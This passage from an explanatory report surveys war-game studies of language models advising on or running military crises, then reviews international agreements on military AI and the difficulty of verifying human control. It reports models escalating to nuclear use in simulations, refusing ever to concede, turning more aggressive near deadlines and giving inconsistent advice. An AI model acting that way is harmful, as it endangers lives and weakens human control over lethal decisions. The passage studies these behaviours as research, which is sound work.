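In the most useful study, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, playing in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, then gave the same scenario to versions of the GPT models. The experts and the models made many of the same broad choices but differed significantly on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, depending on the version and the game's setup. When the researchers had a model invent a discussion among the players, the imaginary players agreed with one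 another too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

That last result is troubling for anyone who hopes to control a model by describing the adviser they want it to be. But the models are now old, and the experts knew no lives were at stake.

An earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had no human players. Eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, even in games that began without a conflict, and its timing was hard to predict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which few governments would choose as an adviser, was the model most willing to use nuclear weapons.

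Newer models are not obviously more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never conceded or surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

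The 95 per cent isn't an estimate of how often a real crisis would go nuclear. The study involved only three models and had no human teams to compare them with. Both humans and models may use nuclear weapons more freely in a game whose rules present them as just another step in escalation. However, Reid Pauly (2018) studied declassified American war games from the Cold War and found that senior human players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, although they too knew they were playing a game.

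The effect of deadlines is probably Payne's most important finding for the speed race. If a model gives bolder advice as a deadline approaches, a state that gives itself less time to decide may get bolder advice too. Models' advice is also inconsistent. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same crisis repeatedly and found that their written recommendations differed in meaning from one run to the next. A president who sees only one answer can't tell whether a second run might have produced a different one.

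In all of these studies the model acted by itself. A government would more likely have officials read a model's advice, and they might reject the aggressive parts or be persuaded by them. The experiments on cadets and officers don't show which they would do, because none of them involved advice about a crisis.

### What states have agreed

Limits that both sides trusted would remove much of the reason to race. Few limits exist so far, and a rival could not verify any of them.

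The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support software, which most international talks leave out. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of their systems, test them, train people to understand the systems' limits and the risk of automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version does not.

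Presidents Biden and Xi partly filled that gap in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement at a meeting, not a treaty, and it covers the final decision but not the software that informs it. A decision would still count as under human control if a president had eight minutes to make it and a machine's assessment that missiles were coming.

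The longest negotiations are those on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of seven countries, with Austria and Brazil among its leaders, asked the convention's review conference in November 2026 to start negotiating a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. But decisions require consensus among all 128 members, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

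The conference instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028, starting in 2027, to "elaborate" an agreement. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that it could also be seen as falling short. Switzerland's ambassador, who chaired the conference, also defended the outcome, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

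China has said it would support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe, which sounds more generous than the American and Russian positions, but it would ban only weapons that meet five criteria at once. The weapon must be lethal, work without any human involvement, be impossible to stop, attack indiscriminately and change its own behaviour beyond what people expect. The ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, or Maven and other software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

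| Agreement | What it covers | Binding? | Can a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI in general, including decision support | No | No, states report on themselves |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| UN talks, 2026 | Autonomous weapons | States will decide after 2028 | There is no agreed text yet |

It is hard to verify that a state requires human approval, because the requirement can be a software setting. Inspectors under nuclear treaties could count missiles, and a state needed months to build more. But a state could show inspectors a system that requires approval and turn the requirement off the same day. Even if the requirement stayed on, inspectors would not learn whether officers read each file or approved it after a glance.

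States could still make their practices somewhat easier for rivals to see. They could publish their rules for approval, tell each other when a system has malfunctioned, and release reviews of mistaken strikes, as Deeks recommends. None of this would prove that a state keeps its checks, but Blue doesn't need proof in the second game. It keeps its own checks as long as it thinks the chance that Red has removed its checks is below one in five, and modest openness might be enough to keep Blue's estimate below that level.
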